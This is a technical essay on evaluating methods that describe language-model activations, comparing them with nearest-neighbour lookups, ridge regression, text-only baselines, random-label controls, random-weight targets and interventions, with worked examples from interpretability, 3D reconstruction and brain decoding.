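A readout may blend many stored labels without having a rule that works far from them. The natural baseline is a linear map from activations to label embeddings, which are vectors that a text-embedding model computes from the labels. Let xᵢ be the stored vectors, which form the rows of a table X, and let yᵢ be the embeddings of their labels. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients, predicts

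ŷ(v) = Σᵢ wᵢ(v) · yᵢ, with wᵢ(v) = vᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the prediction is a weighted sum of all the stored label embeddings. If the vectors are centred and λ is small, the weights are proportional to the inner products of whitened vectors. The linear map is therefore a lookup that uses every neighbour, with a similarity that corrects for uneven variation.

This baseline can also find a topic that is missing from the pool, because ŷ(v) may be closest to the embedding of a held-out topic in the search index. That makes it a much fairer comparison for the 93.7% result than a one-label lookup. Pepper and colleagues trained similar linear probes for questions about a missing entity, and these came within a few points of the adapter, but they didn't apply the probes to the Wikipedia topics.

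Tests on a different kind of vector give further evidence, because blending stored labels helps less when none of them are suitable:

| Method | Llama Scope (hit rate) | Goodfire (hit rate) | Wikipedia (recall@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar affine, trained on Llama Scope | 46.1 | 52.1 | 8.7 |
| Scalar affine, trained on Goodfire | 47.6 | 59.2 | 8.4 |
| Scalar affine, trained on Wikipedia | 39.3 | 47.0 | 79.4 |
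| Full rank, trained on Wikipedia | 22.1 | 32.0 | 93.7 |
| Untrained SelfIE | 30.1 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

The scalar affine adapter trained on Wikipedia beat the untrained method by about ten points on both sets of SAE features, although no Wikipedia topic has a label such as "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages". The full-rank adapter did worse than the untrained method. The rule it learned from Wikipedia topics worked very well on new topics but didn't extend to vectors in other directions. A high score on held-out items of the same kind can therefore reflect interpolation within a small part of the space.

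Transfer between the two sets of SAE features is weaker evidence. Both sets describe layer 19 of nearly the same model, so a lookup in one set could also find good labels for the other.

The transfer from Wikipedia to SAE features didn't recur on Gemma. The scalar affine adapter trained on Wikipedia had a hit rate of 17.1% on SAE features, almost the same as the full-rank adapter's 16.5% and well below untrained SelfIE's 28.5%. For this transfer, the figures don't support Pepper and colleagues' claim that the advantage of simple adapters across datasets replicates on Gemma.

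### Leakage between training and test items

Leakage, where the training set contains near-copies of held-out items, can raise both the readout's score and the lookup's. Suppose 30% of the held-out items have near-copies in the training set, and both methods score 1.0 on these items. If the readout scores 0.6 and the lookup 0.4 on the rest, their overall scores are 0.72 and 0.58. Both scores are too high, but the readout's lead has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.14.

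The readout's lead over the lookup grows instead if the readout trained on the twins but the lookup can't find them, for example because the readout trained on all layers and the lookup searches only one. The readout would then score 0.72 and the lookup 0.40, and more than half of that 0.32 lead would come from the lookup's restricted pool. The reference pool should therefore contain everything the readout trained on, even if the researcher also reports a narrower search.

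Pepper and colleagues' Llama Scope data is open to leakage because it combines dictionaries of about 32,000 and 131,000 features from the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstructions, while more similar features were largely redundant and tended to make them worse. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found features that recurred across dictionary sizes with extremely high similarity and very similar machine-written labels. Those SAEs were trained on text embeddings, so such near-duplicates may be more or less common in a language model's activations.

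Pepper and colleagues describe no check for near-copies between their training and held-out features. Near-copies would help the full-rank adapter most, because it can store them, so they can't explain why adapters with fewer parameters did better on held-out features.

A researcher can prevent most leakage by linking every pair of items whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and keeping each linked group on one side of the split. Detecting leakage afterwards is harder. *PRIVET* (2025), a method for checking whether generated data lies too close to training data, compares the distances from generated items to their nearest training items with the distances among training items. This comparison could miss leakage from a random split, because close pairs would be just as common within the training set as between the training and test sets. *PRIVET* also warns that a good result doesn't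 rule out leakage, because the result depends on the distance metric used.

### Plotting the advantage against distance

A single average combines items that have a near-copy in the pool with items that have no close match. Plotting the readout's advantage against distance separates them:

1. For each held-out item, find the most similar item in the full training set and record the distance, such as 1 minus the cosine. Centre raw activations first.
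2. Score the readout and the lookup on the item with the same metric, and subtract the lookup's score from the readout's.
3. Sort the items by distance, divide them into groups of equal size, and plot the average advantage in each group with its standard error.
4. Mark the typical distance between random pairs, so that readers can see where the nearest neighbour stops being informative.

The shape of the curve helps to distinguish the explanations:

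| Advantage as distance grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Near zero throughout | The readout is about as good as copying at every distance |
| Near zero, then rising | The readout can describe vectors that have no close match, which is the best sign of learned structure |
| Positive and roughly level | Better wording or format, which helps at every distance |
| Highest at short distances, then falling | Averaging or blending, which needs close neighbours |
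| Negative, then positive | The readout blurs items that the lookup can copy, but generalises better |

The readout's advantage over the lookup can rise with distance just because the lookup gets worse, so a rising curve needs a further check. Suppose the lookup falls from 0.7 to 0.1 and the readout from 0.7 to 0.3. The advantage rises from 0 to 0.2, but if a constant answer also scores 0.3, the readout has learned nothing about the most distant items. The plot should therefore show separate scores for the readout, the lookup and a constant baseline. For Pepper and colleagues' adapters, the constant answer could be the description that the model writes for a vector of zeros.

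Distant items may also be harder for other reasons. For example, a rarely active feature may be far from everything else and also have a poor label, which would lower every method's score on it. Comparing items that are active about equally often would reduce this problem.

The test also needs many items. On the 1,550 held-out features of Li and colleagues, the lookup's average judge score had a standard error of 1.0 point. Splitting those features into ten groups of 155 would raise the standard error to about 3.2 points in each group. The standard error of the difference between two methods would be somewhat larger if their errors are independent. An advantage that rises from 0 to 20 points across the groups would be easy to see, but a rise from 10 to 14 could be chance.

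## What does losing to these baselines show?

A readout can lose to a nearest-neighbour lookup or a same-category baseline for at least four reasons. The readout may have failed to learn. The held-out activations may be so close to labelled ones that copying the nearest neighbour's label is good enough. The metric may give credit for answers that only get the category right. Or the baseline may have used information the readout didn't have.

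The two scores alone can't separate these causes, but other observations can:

| Cause of the loss | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The readout failed to learn | A simpler model with the same inputs and labels does better, even on items with no close neighbour |
| Copying suffices | The lookup wins only on items with a close match, and loses its lead once the researcher deletes near-copies from the pool |
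| The metric rewards the category | The readout loses on the graded score but wins on exact match or within-category accuracy |
| The baseline had extra information | The baseline loses its lead when it may use only what the readout receives |

A readout can lose to a baseline for several reasons at once. The imaginary readout that scored 0.40 against the same-category baseline's 0.51 lost because the metric gave half credit for the category and because the baseline took the category from the answer key.

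### Why a loss doesn't show that the activation lacks the information

When a readout loses to a nearest-neighbour lookup, the activation probably contains the information the readout missed. The lookup's only information about the held-out item is its activation, so if the lookup clearly beats a constant answer, the extra accuracy must come from that activation, which the readout also received. For example, the Qwen3-8B explainer of Li and colleagues lost to lookup on full activations, but their self-explainer beat both on the same activations.

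Losing to the same-category baseline doesn't show what information the activation contains, because that baseline never uses the activation. A readout that printed random words would lose even if every activation fully encoded its label.

A lookup and a readout can also both miss information that is present. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers, and the label is "yes" when two particular numbers have the same sign and "no" otherwise. The nearest stored activation depends mostly on the other 4,094 numbers, so the lookup is right about half the time. A linear probe does no better, because neither number predicts the label on its own. A small nonlinear network given only those two numbers could learn the rule. So even when every method in a paper fails, the result shows only that those methods failed with that amount of training data.

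### When retrieval beat 3D reconstruction

Researchers suspected that trained systems were only looking up their training examples before most activation readouts existed. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) tested three networks that produce an object's 3D shape from one picture. The objects came from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models in 55 classes such as aeroplanes and chairs. They used 70% of each class for training and 20% for testing.

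They compared the networks with two systems that can't construct a new shape from a picture:

- **Clustering** sorted the training shapes into 500 groups. A classifier chose a group for each picture, and the system returned that group's average shape.
- **Retrieval** trained a network to convert a picture into a list of 512 numbers that describes a shape, then returned the training shape with the most similar list.

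Retrieval is like a nearest-neighbour lookup with a learned similarity measure, and clustering is like a same-category baseline that must also predict the category. Both use a trained image network, so they are stronger than the untrained baselines for activation readouts.

The main score was intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together. If each shape fills 100 small cubes and they share 60, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. Retrieval had the highest mean and median IoU of the five systems and was best in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat two of the three networks.

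Tatarchenko and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly recognise objects instead of reconstructing them. They also report that, in most classes, a statistical test could not distinguish the networks' IoU scores from those of the two recognition systems. This is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it sounds, because a test can miss a real difference, and two systems can have the same distribution of scores while doing well on different objects. Comparing the scores object by object would have been more informative.

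The paper is more useful for explaining why retrieval did so well. For each test object, the researchers used the true shape to find the closest shape in the training set. Returning that shape beat every other method by a wide margin, so a typical test object had a very similar training object. Copying a training shape was therefore enough to get the best score, regardless of what the networks had learned.

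Two features of the test also favoured retrieval. First, all the shapes in a class faced the same way. When Tatarchenko and colleagues rotated each target shape to match the camera's view, two of the networks got slightly worse and retrieval got worse by more. Limited capacity may explain some of retrieval's drop, because it also had to learn a separate target for every view. Second, the metric was too lenient. A shape with an IoU of 0.59 can still look quite different from the true one, and half of the winning system's predictions scored below 0.43.

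The researchers then used a stricter score, which counts only surface points within 1% of the volume's width from their correct position. With this score and the rotated shapes, retrieval no longer clearly won. It scored 0.20 on chairs and 0.23 on cabinets, while the best network scored 0.27 and 0.33. That network also beat the closest training shape, which scored 0.23 on chairs and 0.27 on cabinets, although the researchers chose that shape by IoU, so copying a different one might have scored higher. The networks must therefore have been doing more than recognition in at least some classes, which the first comparison did not show.

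*Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (2020) replied with results from a related task, completing a 3D shape from a partial set of surface points. It added a retrieval baseline to check whether its own network was "just doing classification". Retrieval averaged 0.44, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for two other learned methods, and the paper's own network also beat it. Learned methods therefore don't always lose to retrieval on 3D shapes. This doesn't refute the 2019 result, because a partial set of points, unlike a picture, gives exact positions for some of the surface.

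### When a brain decoder recovers only familiar categories

In brain decoding, the concern was that test images came from the same few categories as the training images. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* examines two methods that predict features of an image and its caption from a brain scan, then use an image generator to make a picture from those features. Both had produced impressive results on the Natural Scene Dataset. The researchers found that the dataset's images form only about 40 clusters, each of which can be described by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and that most of these clusters appear in both the training and test sets.

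They compared the features predicted from each scan with the true features of the test image the person was looking at and of all 8,859 training images. The test image was the best match almost 0% of the time. The same check would work for activation readouts, by counting how often an answer is closer to some training label than to the correct one.

To test unfamiliar categories, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they removed one cluster at a time from the training set, then checked which of the 40 clusters the predicted features matched best. A control removed the same number of training images without excluding any cluster. Accuracy fell sharply for every cluster when its images were missing from training, often to 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing. The predicted features instead matched clusters that were still in the training set. The same predictions often still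 scored above 50% on the easier test of choosing between the correct image and one other.

This is partly because a ridge regression can only return weighted sums of its training targets. If those targets are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), every prediction has 0 as its third number, so the regression can never predict (0, 0, 1), however clearly the brain scan or activation represents it. The researchers call this "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, predictions for new clusters improved as the training set covered more clusters. A linear map from activations to label embeddings has the same limit, so its failure on a new kind of label may show only that the training labels were not varied enough.

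The brain scans contained more information than the failing methods extracted. An older method called iCNN, which uses features from an image-recognition network, produced faithful pictures from the same scans. Some of its features also identified the correct test image among the 8,860 candidates at a moderate rate. Two of the study's authors helped to develop iCNN, so an independent comparison would be useful, but the point about the scans holds even if iCNN isn't the best method.

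The researchers also tried Deeprecon, a dataset with no overlap between training and test categories. The two caption-based methods produced realistic but wrong pictures, even when the person had seen a plain geometric shape. This comparison alone doesn't prove that overlap was the cause, because Deeprecon has only about 1,200 training images. The cluster experiment is better evidence, since both conditions used the same amount of training data.

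Two further checks help locate a failure. In one, the researchers skipped the brain scan and gave each image generator the true features of the target image. The caption-based methods still drew pictures that matched the target in meaning but not in appearance, so some of their error would remain even if the scan were decoded perfectly. For a readout with a projection and a language model, the equivalent would be to give the language model a perfectly translated activation.

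The other check concerned one of the original studies, which had generated five pictures per scan and shown the one closest to the true image. The researchers shuffled each measurement across the test images, which destroyed any information about individual images, and picking the closest of five still produced convincing pictures. Using the correct answer to choose among a method's attempts can therefore hide a loss to a baseline, just as giving the baseline the correct answer can create one.

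### A retrieval baseline and a retrieval oracle

A lookup is a fair baseline only if it searches with something the readout also receives. A retrieval oracle searches with the correct answer, which the readout does not receive. A study of cells shows how much the two kinds of lookup can differ.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, examined models that predict how suppressing one gene changes the activity of other genes in a cell. They scored the predicted changes by their correlation with the measured changes across 2,000 genes. They paired three pretrained encoders, which represent the cells, with the same decoder design, which makes the prediction, and tested each pair on four cell lines, giving twelve combinations.

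For each held-out gene, their oracle finds the five training-set responses most similar to the measured response and returns their weighted average. It beat the trained decoder in all twelve combinations, by 0.064 to 0.268, with an average of 0.137. Copying only the nearest response beat the decoder by 0.118 on average.

The oracle's lead is best understood as the gap between the decoder and roughly the best score that copying could reach, though it is easy to mistake for another loss to nearest-neighbour lookup. The oracle searches with the measured response, which is exactly what the decoder has to predict, so nobody could run this search before the experiment, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It also chooses its neighbours by their cosine similarity over the same 2,000 genes, which is almost the quantity that the score measures.

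The paper's other comparisons are fairer:

| Predictor | Information about the held-out gene | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a random training gene | None | 0.138 |
| Average training response | None | 0.257 |
| Co-expression lookup | Which genes vary together with it in untreated cells | 0.258 |
| Ridge regression | The decoder's own input embeddings | 0.367 to 0.398 |
| Trained decoders | The same embeddings, with individual cells instead of their average | 0.337 to 0.438 |
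| Retrieval oracle | Its measured response | About 0.52 |

The oracle's score is approximate because it comes from adding the oracle's lead over the decoders to their scores, and the two sets of held-out genes differ slightly.

All three decoders beat the only real lookup in the table, by 0.08 to 0.18, but that lookup is a weak baseline because it does no better than predicting the average training response. Ridge regression is a better test of whether a decoder has learned to use its inputs. The decoder with the scGPT encoder scored 0.337, while a ridge regression on the same inputs scored 0.367, so the inputs contained information for a better prediction that the decoder did not use. The best decoder beat its ridge regression by 0.04.

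Distance to the training set helps distinguish the causes further. The decoders' scores fell steadily as the held-out response got further from the nearest training response. On responses with no close match, the three decoders scored between 0.07 and 0.14, and each scored lower than the ridge regression trained on that decoder's inputs. Most of their accuracy thus came from genes with close neighbours, and they did not learn a rule that worked well elsewhere. However, no method scored above 0.19 on these distant responses in any cell line.

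A lookup that searches with the held-out activation is a fair baseline for an activation readout. An oracle version would search with the correct label and return the stored label that scored highest against it. Its score can be worth reporting as a ceiling for any method that copies a single label, but a readout that scores below it hasn't lost to a usable method, because the oracle needs the correct label. If the lookup scores 0.40, the readout 0.45 and the oracle 0.70, the pool contains much better labels than the lookup found, and a better similarity measure might well beat the readout. If the readout scores 0.75, its descriptions are better than any that a copying method could return.

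### The autoencoder that lost to a constant

A readout can lose to a constant for a fairly harmless reason, though this looks worse than losing to a lookup because a constant uses nothing from the activation.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations from a broad mix of text, so they easily beat a constant there. An informal analysis later tested open-weight autoencoders of this kind on about 900 competition maths problems, using the activation just before the target model gave its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, most reconstructions were further from the original activation than a constant, the average activation over the maths problems. Among 39 of the easier problems that Qwen had answered correctly, only 10 reconstructions were closer than that average.

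This constant is much harder to beat than the mean over general text, because activations from the same position in similar problems differ less from each other than activations from unrelated texts do. Suppose an autoencoder has an average squared error of 0.3. If activations from general text have an average squared distance of 1.0 from their mean, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance. If activations from maths problems have an average squared distance of only 0.2 from their mean, the same error is 1.5 times the constant's, and the autoencoder loses. The constant also uses the average of the maths activations, which the autoencoder does not receive.

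An offset, meaning an error that is the same for every item, can make the loss larger. Let eᵢ be the reconstruction of activation i minus the original, and let b be the average of these errors. Then

average ‖eᵢ‖² = ‖b‖² + average ‖eᵢ − b‖²

Suppose the constant's average squared error is 1.0, and the autoencoder's is the sum of ‖b‖² = 0.8 and a remaining term of 0.7. The autoencoder loses to the constant with an error of 1.5, but without the offset b its error would be 0.7, which is lower than the constant's.

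Something similar happened with Qwen. The analysis subtracted the average reconstruction from each reconstruction, added the average original activation, and rescaled the result to length 1. More than 75% of the corrected reconstructions then beat the constant. Leaving half the problems out when calculating the averages made little difference, so the correction was not just fitting the test items. A more flexible correction, which searched for the best vector to add, did overfit, and its error on problems left out of the search was about twice the constant's.

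The offset is the same for every problem, so removing it adds no information about any individual problem. The corrected reconstructions could beat the constant only because they already differed from each other in roughly the right way. The uncorrected reconstructions' loss to the constant was therefore compatible with the autoencoder having captured real content about each problem.

The autoencoder could distinguish one problem from another but missed a detail the answer depended on. When only a key number in a problem was changed, Qwen's reconstructions hardly reflected the change. Correcting for a shared offset could not restore the missing detail.

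It is also unclear which part of the autoencoder caused the offset. The reconstructor alone could have shifted every vector in the same direction, which would not have made the descriptions that people read any worse.

Readouts that only produce text can also have offsets, such as a tendency to answer "No" or to add the same irrelevant sentence to every description. Comparing each answer's score on its own label with its scores on other items' labels helps, because an offset that lowers both equally doesn't change the difference.

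## Which further controls separate reading an activation from guessing?

A readout can beat both a nearest-neighbour lookup and a random pick from the correct category without reporting anything the target model has inferred. Suppose the target model processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the readout has to name the man's country. A readout built on a language model can recover the name from the activation and answer "Pakistan" because it has learned that such names are common there. It would give the same answer even if the target model represented Mohammad Aziz as French.

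This readout reconstructs the input text and then generates an answer using information learned in its own training. Neither baseline can detect this, because neither accounts for what can be inferred from a name. Detecting it requires controls that remove possible sources of the answer one at a time.

### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline gives a language model the input text and the question, but no activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* compared this baseline with two readouts, Patchscopes, which is untrained, and LIT, the trained readout from the LatentQA paper. The comparison used six kinds of factual question from earlier readout papers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and readout, LIT and the text-only baseline each averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged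 38%. With a Ministral model, the text-only baseline scored 68% and LIT scored 61%.

So a model can answer these questions without activations, but LIT may still have used them. On Llama, LIT did significantly better than the text-only baseline on athletes' sports and positions.

To test whether text inversion was possible, the researchers next trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. With activations from every token at one layer, this method also averaged 64%. With a single activation, it averaged about 30%, compared with about 10% for Patchscopes on the same layer. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain LIT's score, although this doesn't prove that LIT works by reconstructing the text.

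Bauer and colleagues found a case where activations seemed to help. They asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack (revise its line of reasoning). As a text-only baseline, they gave Qwen3-8B the full text and the same question. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5, below the baseline. It matched the baseline with activations from about 20 positions and passed it with 50, scoring 2.10. A test on one position would have missed this, so a paper should report how the score changes with the number of positions.

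The result doesn't rule out text inversion, because 50 activations also reveal more of the text than one. The oracle was also trained to answer questions about activations, while the baseline had no matching training. A fairer baseline would train the same model on the same questions, with text in place of activations. Bauer and colleagues ran such a baseline once and found similar performance, but they were too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence.

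Even a tie with a text-only baseline that starts from the target's own weights would be hard to interpret, because the baseline can compute much the same activations as it reads the text. Bauer and colleagues point out that an oracle that tied would be no better than text for monitoring, but would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains something or for auditing a different model.

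The comparison is more informative when the questions are hard to answer from the text alone. For their training data, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. A researcher can check the first condition by running a text-only model on the questions.

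### Facts that only the target model has learned

A stricter test teaches the target model facts that the readout can't know. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers fine-tuned target models on about 36,000 biographies and interviews, in three versions:

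- In the plausible version, the facts fit the names. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the people have each other's facts. Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, both names and facts are made up. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The target then processed "My name is..." followed by a name, and the readout had to name the person's country from the activations:

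| Facts the target learned | Text-only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers swapped the labels and scored LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the plausible facts, which that target had not learned. LIT gave the plausible country 94% of the time, so its answers must have come mainly from what the names suggest. LIT had scored twice as high as the untrained text-only baseline on the plausible facts, but beating that baseline isn't enough to show that LIT reads the target. LIT had learned to answer briefly, while the baseline often failed to answer within the 20-token limit.

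The zeros on the fantasy facts are harder to interpret. The fantasy target could complete a sentence about a person's country correctly 86% of the time, so it had learned the facts. But nothing in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" requires the target to recall his country, so the activation may not contain it, in which case even a perfect readout would fail.

A later experiment with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per question gives only weak evidence on this. A linear probe averaged about 25% accuracy across the six attributes, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common answers. LIT averaged 24% after the researchers also trained its language model on facts about invented people.

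The reverse control uses a readout trained on facts about the invented people and a target that wasn't. LIT averaged 27% in this case, slightly more than when the target had been trained on the facts. The target has no information about these people, so the score must come from what the readout learned in training or from guessing. This control takes little compute because it only requires running the finished readout on an unmodified target.

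There is also evidence that readouts can recover facts learned only by the target. Karvonen and colleagues used prompts that did not mention the models' secret words, and their oracle had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models. It named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. These models had learned to give hints about one word, so their activations may represent that word even when the prompt doesn't call for it. This could explain why the oracle succeeded where LIT failed, but the methods also differ in their training, so the results don't isolate the cause.

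Karvonen and colleagues also gave their oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's activations on the same prompt. Because the text is identical in both, much of the information about it should cancel out, leaving less for text inversion to use. The oracle identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as earlier interpretability methods did.

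### Changing the activation or the question

Shuffling the activations pairs each question with another item's activation. If a readout is right 60% of the time with the correct activations and 35% with shuffled ones, it can get the 35% from the wording of the questions and how common each answer is. Shuffling only within a category tests whether the readout gets information finer than the category from the activation. If it does equally well when Lisbon's activation replaces Oslo's, it has read only the category.

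If the question is always the same, shuffling the activations gives the same result as scoring each answer against other items' labels, so there's no need to run the readout again. Shuffling doesn't detect text inversion, because the information about the text moves with the activation.

Bauer and colleagues include a test that keeps the words the same and changes the text before them. For example, the activations could be taken at the words "she walked to the bank" after a passage about fishing and after one about mortgages. A readout that only recovers the words at those positions would produce the same output both times. A different output shows that the readout uses more than those words, but it could still be reconstructing the earlier text. The output also has to be correct, because otherwise a readout could pass by varying its output at random.

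The opposite check holds the activation fixed and rewords the question. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, rewording the questions without changing their meaning lowered LIT's accuracy by an average of 4.4 points and Patchscopes' by 1.4. For one kind of question, performance dropped by as much as 60%. Adding a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is...", hurt performance more, especially for LIT. An answer that follows the suggestion reflects the question's wording rather than the activation.

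Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree can't replace these controls, because it filters out unstable guesses but wouldn't filter out a stable one, such as "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz. When Bauer and colleagues accepted a secret word only if at least eight of ten answers agreed, precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed.

### Random labels

A control task replaces the real labels with random ones to measure how much a readout can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it every time the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising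 its tag. They call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real tags, but the large network can memorise far more. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents, even though the network may not have memorised the real tags.

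Control tasks, which measure how much a readout can memorise, are closely related to nearest-neighbour lookup. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup with no trained parameters, which returns the tag the word had in the training set, or the most common tag if the word is new. A lookup on the real labels measures how accurate copying would be.

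A control task needs items that recur across the training and test sets, as words do. If every SAE feature gets its own random label, a held-out feature's label is unrelated to the training set, so all methods score at chance. A researcher could instead collect several activations for each Wikipedia topic, give each topic a random label, and test on new activations of the same topics.

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the readout. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Some activations make it easier to recognise individual words, and so to memorise their labels. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare readouts on the same activations.

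A more targeted version shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Its control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could do well only by learning which positions usually succeed. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than the position. Shuffling labels within each category would similarly test whether a readout has learned only which labels are common in that category.

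### Target models with random weights

A target model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both trained and randomised versions of several open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify text that activated the features.

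In many settings, descriptions of features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones, particularly for larger models. Scores were near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise, so that the same word no longer had a consistent vector. Much of the score may therefore reflect which words are in the text. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "Tokyo" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about cities.

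However, features from randomised models tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The average description score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

For a learned readout, the researcher should train a second readout from scratch on the randomised target. Reusing the original readout would be unfair, since it might fail only because the vectors are unfamiliar. If both readouts score equally well, the test can't support a claim about what the target learned during training. It could still show that activations contain information about the input.

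### Linear probes

A linear probe can't write a text and reason from it, so comparing a readout with one helps show whether the readout needs its language ability. In Pepper and colleagues' test of missing entities, the linear probe came within six points of the adapter when each used its best layer, so most of the adapter's success doesn't require a language model to interpret the activation.

The adapter may have gained the remaining six points by reading information that the probe missed, or its language model may have recovered "The Republic" from the activation and supplied "Plato" from its own knowledge. A text-only baseline wouldn't settle this, because any model that knows the book could answer. A better test would use a target that had learned to attribute *The Republic* to someone else.

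The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. Their accuracy on those tasks is therefore no evidence that they read activations in a more sophisticated way than probes do. The oracles can still be useful, because one oracle can answer many questions while a probe answers only one. Probes need the same controls because they can also learn to recognise cues in the text.

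### Interventions on the activation

None of the controls so far show whether the target model uses the information that a readout reports. An intervention tests this by changing part of the activation. If u is a direction of length 1 that seems to represent a person's country, and h₂ is an activation from someone of another country, the edited activation is

h′ = h + (⟨h₂, u⟩ − ⟨h, u⟩) · u

This gives h the same component along u as h₂ and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researcher gives h′ to the readout, and also puts it back into the target model and lets the model continue:

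| | Target's behaviour changes to match | Target's behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Readout's answer changes to match | The readout reports something the target uses | The readout reports something the target doesn't seem to use here |
| Readout's answer stays the same | The readout gets its answer from elsewhere, such as a name in the text | The direction probably doesn't represent the country |

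The upper-right cell covers an oracle that infers a user is Irish from scattered cues when the target did not infer this. A useful control is an edit of the same size along a random direction, which should change neither the readout's answer nor the target's behaviour in the expected way. If it changes either that way, the original effect may come from damaging the activation rather than changing the country it represents.

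### Fair scoring

These comparisons are fair only if each method gets the same number of attempts. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Patchscopes inserted each activation into every layer of the readout and counted as correct if any of the resulting answers was right. On the shuffled facts, it scored 24% on favourite sports and 27% on board games. A text-only model given the same number of attempts scored 19% on both, so repeated guessing, rather than knowledge of the target, could explain most of the Patchscopes result.

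Choosing the best attempt can also require knowing the correct answer. A user could choose among six descriptions of an SAE feature without knowing the correct label, by checking which one produces text that activates the feature. But choosing the description closest to the correct Wikipedia topic requires knowing the topic, so the score of Pepper and colleagues' adapter with one attempt is a better guide to practical use than its higher score with six.

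Comparisons should also use paired tests, which compare two methods item by item. For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test ignores items on which both methods are right or both are wrong. If only the first method is right on b items and only the second on c, the difference in standard errors is approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Pepper and colleagues looked for the missing entity in 500 prompts. The trained adapter found it in 455 and untrained SelfIE in 282. The adapter alone succeeded in 175 prompts (b) and SelfIE alone in two (c), so z is about 13, which rules out chance. The adapter's lead over the linear probe, six points or 30 prompts, is less clear. If the adapter alone were right on 40 prompts and the probe alone on 10, z would be 4.2. If those counts were 165 and 135, z would be only 1.7, and chance could explain the gap.

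The final requirement is to choose a label with one set of random seeds and report its score with another, as Pepper and colleagues do with their two rounds of scoring. Otherwise the reported score can be greatly inflated. If six identical copies of a label with a true hit rate of 50% were each scored on ten generated texts, the highest of the six scores would average about 70%.

This matters for reading the paper itself, because its versions give different results. At first sight, the score of the original labels on Llama-3.3-70B fell from 63% to 50%. But the 63% belongs to the baseline that adds five paraphrases to the original label, and the 50% to the baseline that repeats the original label six times. Comparing each method with itself gives smaller changes:

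| Features and method | Higher figures | Lower figures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, repeated label | 54.8 | 50.0 | −4.8 |
| 70B, label plus paraphrases | 63.4 | 60.4 | −3.0 |
| 70B, scalar affine adapter | 71.4 | 66.8 | −4.6 |
| 8B Goodfire, repeated label | 59.0 | 50.8 | −8.2 |
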